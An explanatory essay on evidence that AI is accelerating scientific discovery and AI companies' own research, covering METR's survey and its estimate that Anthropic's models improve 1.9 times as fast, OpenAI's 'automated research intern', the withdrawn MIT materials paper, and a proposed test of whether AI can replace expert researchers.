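The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%, according to the security company VulnCheck, which METR quotes. Many of the new finds may not matter much, as with the AI-written software that added little to total downloads. Or defenders may have fixed the flaws before anyone could use them, which would make the discoveries very useful. It is too early to tell,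 because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

The number of papers is a poor measure of discovery in mathematics, since AI also makes it easier to write papers that contain no discovery. Lists of famous problems are a better measure, but they are short. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, showed no speed-up and no solutions credited to AI.

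METR found the flat algorithm records puzzling because researchers had reported using AI to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. In the nanoGPT contest, where people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five AI contributions accounted for only a small part of the progress. One possible explanation is that AI companies are keeping more efficient training methods secret, as they have good reason to do. Those methods would not count as discoveries under a definition that requires public knowledge.

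Parts of the survey were soon out of date. In August, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open, and nobody had improved the theoretical limit on the speed of matrix multiplication since 2024. By the end of November, OpenAI had apparently settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge and Claude had a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts also lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from 2.3713 to about 2.25, a reduction roughly 50 times as large as all those from 2010 to 2024 combined. The evidence that mathematics is speeding up is therefore much stronger than it was when METR called an acceleration "likely".

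The survey has other limits. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain. It also covers fields where results are easy to check, which may be where AI helps most. Biology and chemistry have no comparable count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which mainly covers 2025, says the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

### What happens to scientists who use AI

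Another approach is to compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans did this on a large scale in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026). Evans is the sociologist who earlier studied how online journals affected citations.

They trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI in their research, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. Compared with scientists who did not use AI, those who did:

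- published 3.02 times as many papers
- received 4.84 times as many citations
- became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier

Hao and colleagues also mapped papers by subject, placing similar ones close together. The papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. They also led to 22% less engagement between scientists, meaning that researchers who built on the same paper were less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data and away from newer ones.

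The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Scientists who adopt new methods early may also have more money, students or ambition. The study counts decades of ordinary machine learning as AI, so it provides little evidence about recent agents. And three times as many papers doesn't mean three times as many discoveries, particularly if many of the papers cover the same topics. The study is better evidence that AI speeds up individual scientists than that it speeds up science as a whole. It can't test whether AI can replace researchers, because every paper had human authors.

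An experiment would be stronger evidence, and for six months people thought they had one. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He wrote that an unnamed company had given an AI tool for designing materials to more than 1,000 of its scientists in waves, and that those still waiting served as a control group.

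Quanta Magazine, one of many outlets that covered the paper, reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, obtained 39% more patents and created 17% more products. The most productive tenth reportedly increased their output by 81%, supposedly because they were good at recognising the AI's worst suggestions. More than 80% of the scientists who used the tool reportedly said they had become less satisfied with their jobs.

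The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor publicly praised the paper. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them how the tool worked and why he had never heard of such a laboratory. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT. In May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked people to stop discussing the research. It did not publish details of the review, citing student privacy.

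Nobody outside could examine the company, the tool or the data behind the paper. It had seemed to answer the question that divides people, with a control group and a believable explanation of why expertise still mattered. MIT's statement means the paper is no evidence either way on whether AI helps materials scientists. The case is also a reason for caution about other striking figures that outsiders can't check, including most of those from AI companies.

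### How AI companies measure their own research

AI companies have good data on how research changes as AI does more of it, because their staff use the newest models all day and the software records that use.

Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as of August 2026, uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company into more than 60 tasks in six categories, and rated how far AI automates each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most here:

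- **AL0:** AI is not involved.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4:** AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies the problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it to use without anyone's involvement.

The share of work at AL4 was below 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise happened in five months. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

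Although AI "leads" the work at AL4, a person still writes the prompt and supervises, so the 26% does not mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. Anthropic also used its own models to rate its own work, based on internal documents such as Slack messages. A model might count a task as AI-led because two colleagues made a decision over lunch and didn't write it down.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to determine that it had reached this milestone. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

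But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the definition includes longer tasks than these. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with unclear outcomes. It also found that agents did very little high-level planning, and it says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

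The intervention figure would be more useful if OpenAI had described the interventions. Telling the system "keep going" would count the same as telling it "your test data is contaminated", but only the second needs a researcher. OpenAI next plans to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

### Whether Anthropic's research has doubled its pace

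These figures describe who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
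2. AI's contribution to the research, and not growth in computing power, could plausibly explain the change.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found no sustained doubling of this kind. METR was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

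METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to private data and staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used mainly as an assistant while remaining in control.

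Anthropic then changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, a judgment it based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

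METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a whole research programme, because it comes from outsiders who saw the data, but it has serious weaknesses. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the benchmark index behind the estimate measures easily checked tasks, and so may exaggerate real progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR, though less blindly than they had to trust Toner-Rodgers, because METR is a known organisation that describes what it had to leave out. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating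 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By the formula, if AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster. This is one way to reconcile the polls with a pace that has only doubled.

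The staff also probably overestimated. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey. Newer models do seem to speed programmers up, but according to METR's progress report of February 2026, such trials have become unreliable because some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, to avoid working without AI.

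Some people extrapolate from a doubling to full automation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that by naive extrapolation, AI systems will be improving themselves without people in less than a year. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks, which supports this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. The formula is a reason for caution, because AI can double the speed by taking over only a little more than half of the work, and the easiest half probably goes first. For full automation, AI would also have to choose problems and judge results, which OpenAI says its people still do.

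### What would show replacement

The clearest evidence would come from withdrawing the expert staff from a research programme and finding that the rate and quality of its accepted results did not change. A fair test could work like this:

1. The organisers pair up similar research programmes and pick one from each pair at random.
2. The chosen programmes lose all their expert staff, including those who select problems, steer the agents and check the results. Technicians stay and follow the agents' instructions, and the budget stays the same.
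3. The test runs for several years, so that the agents can't rely on questions the experts left behind.
4. Outside specialists decide which results to accept without knowing which programme produced them. They also count later corrections and withdrawals.

Suppose the programmes with experts average 20 accepted results a year. If the programmes without experts also average about 20, of similar importance, AI has replaced the experts in those programmes. If they average 12, AI can do much of the work alone, but the experts still make a difference. Producing 200 results of which the specialists accept 12 would be no better, since somebody would have to sort through the 200 to find those 12.

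Even a clear success would show only that a programme can do without its own experts. It wouldn't show that a whole field can, because the outside specialists would still be judging the work and the models would still be learning from papers that people elsewhere had written.

AI companies could start with a smaller test. For three months, half of a company's research teams could let agents decide which experiments to continue, while the other half decided for themselves. The company could then compare how many improvements from each half made it into the next model. Cuts in research staff couldn't replace this test, because a company can dismiss researchers to save money and accept that it will discover less.
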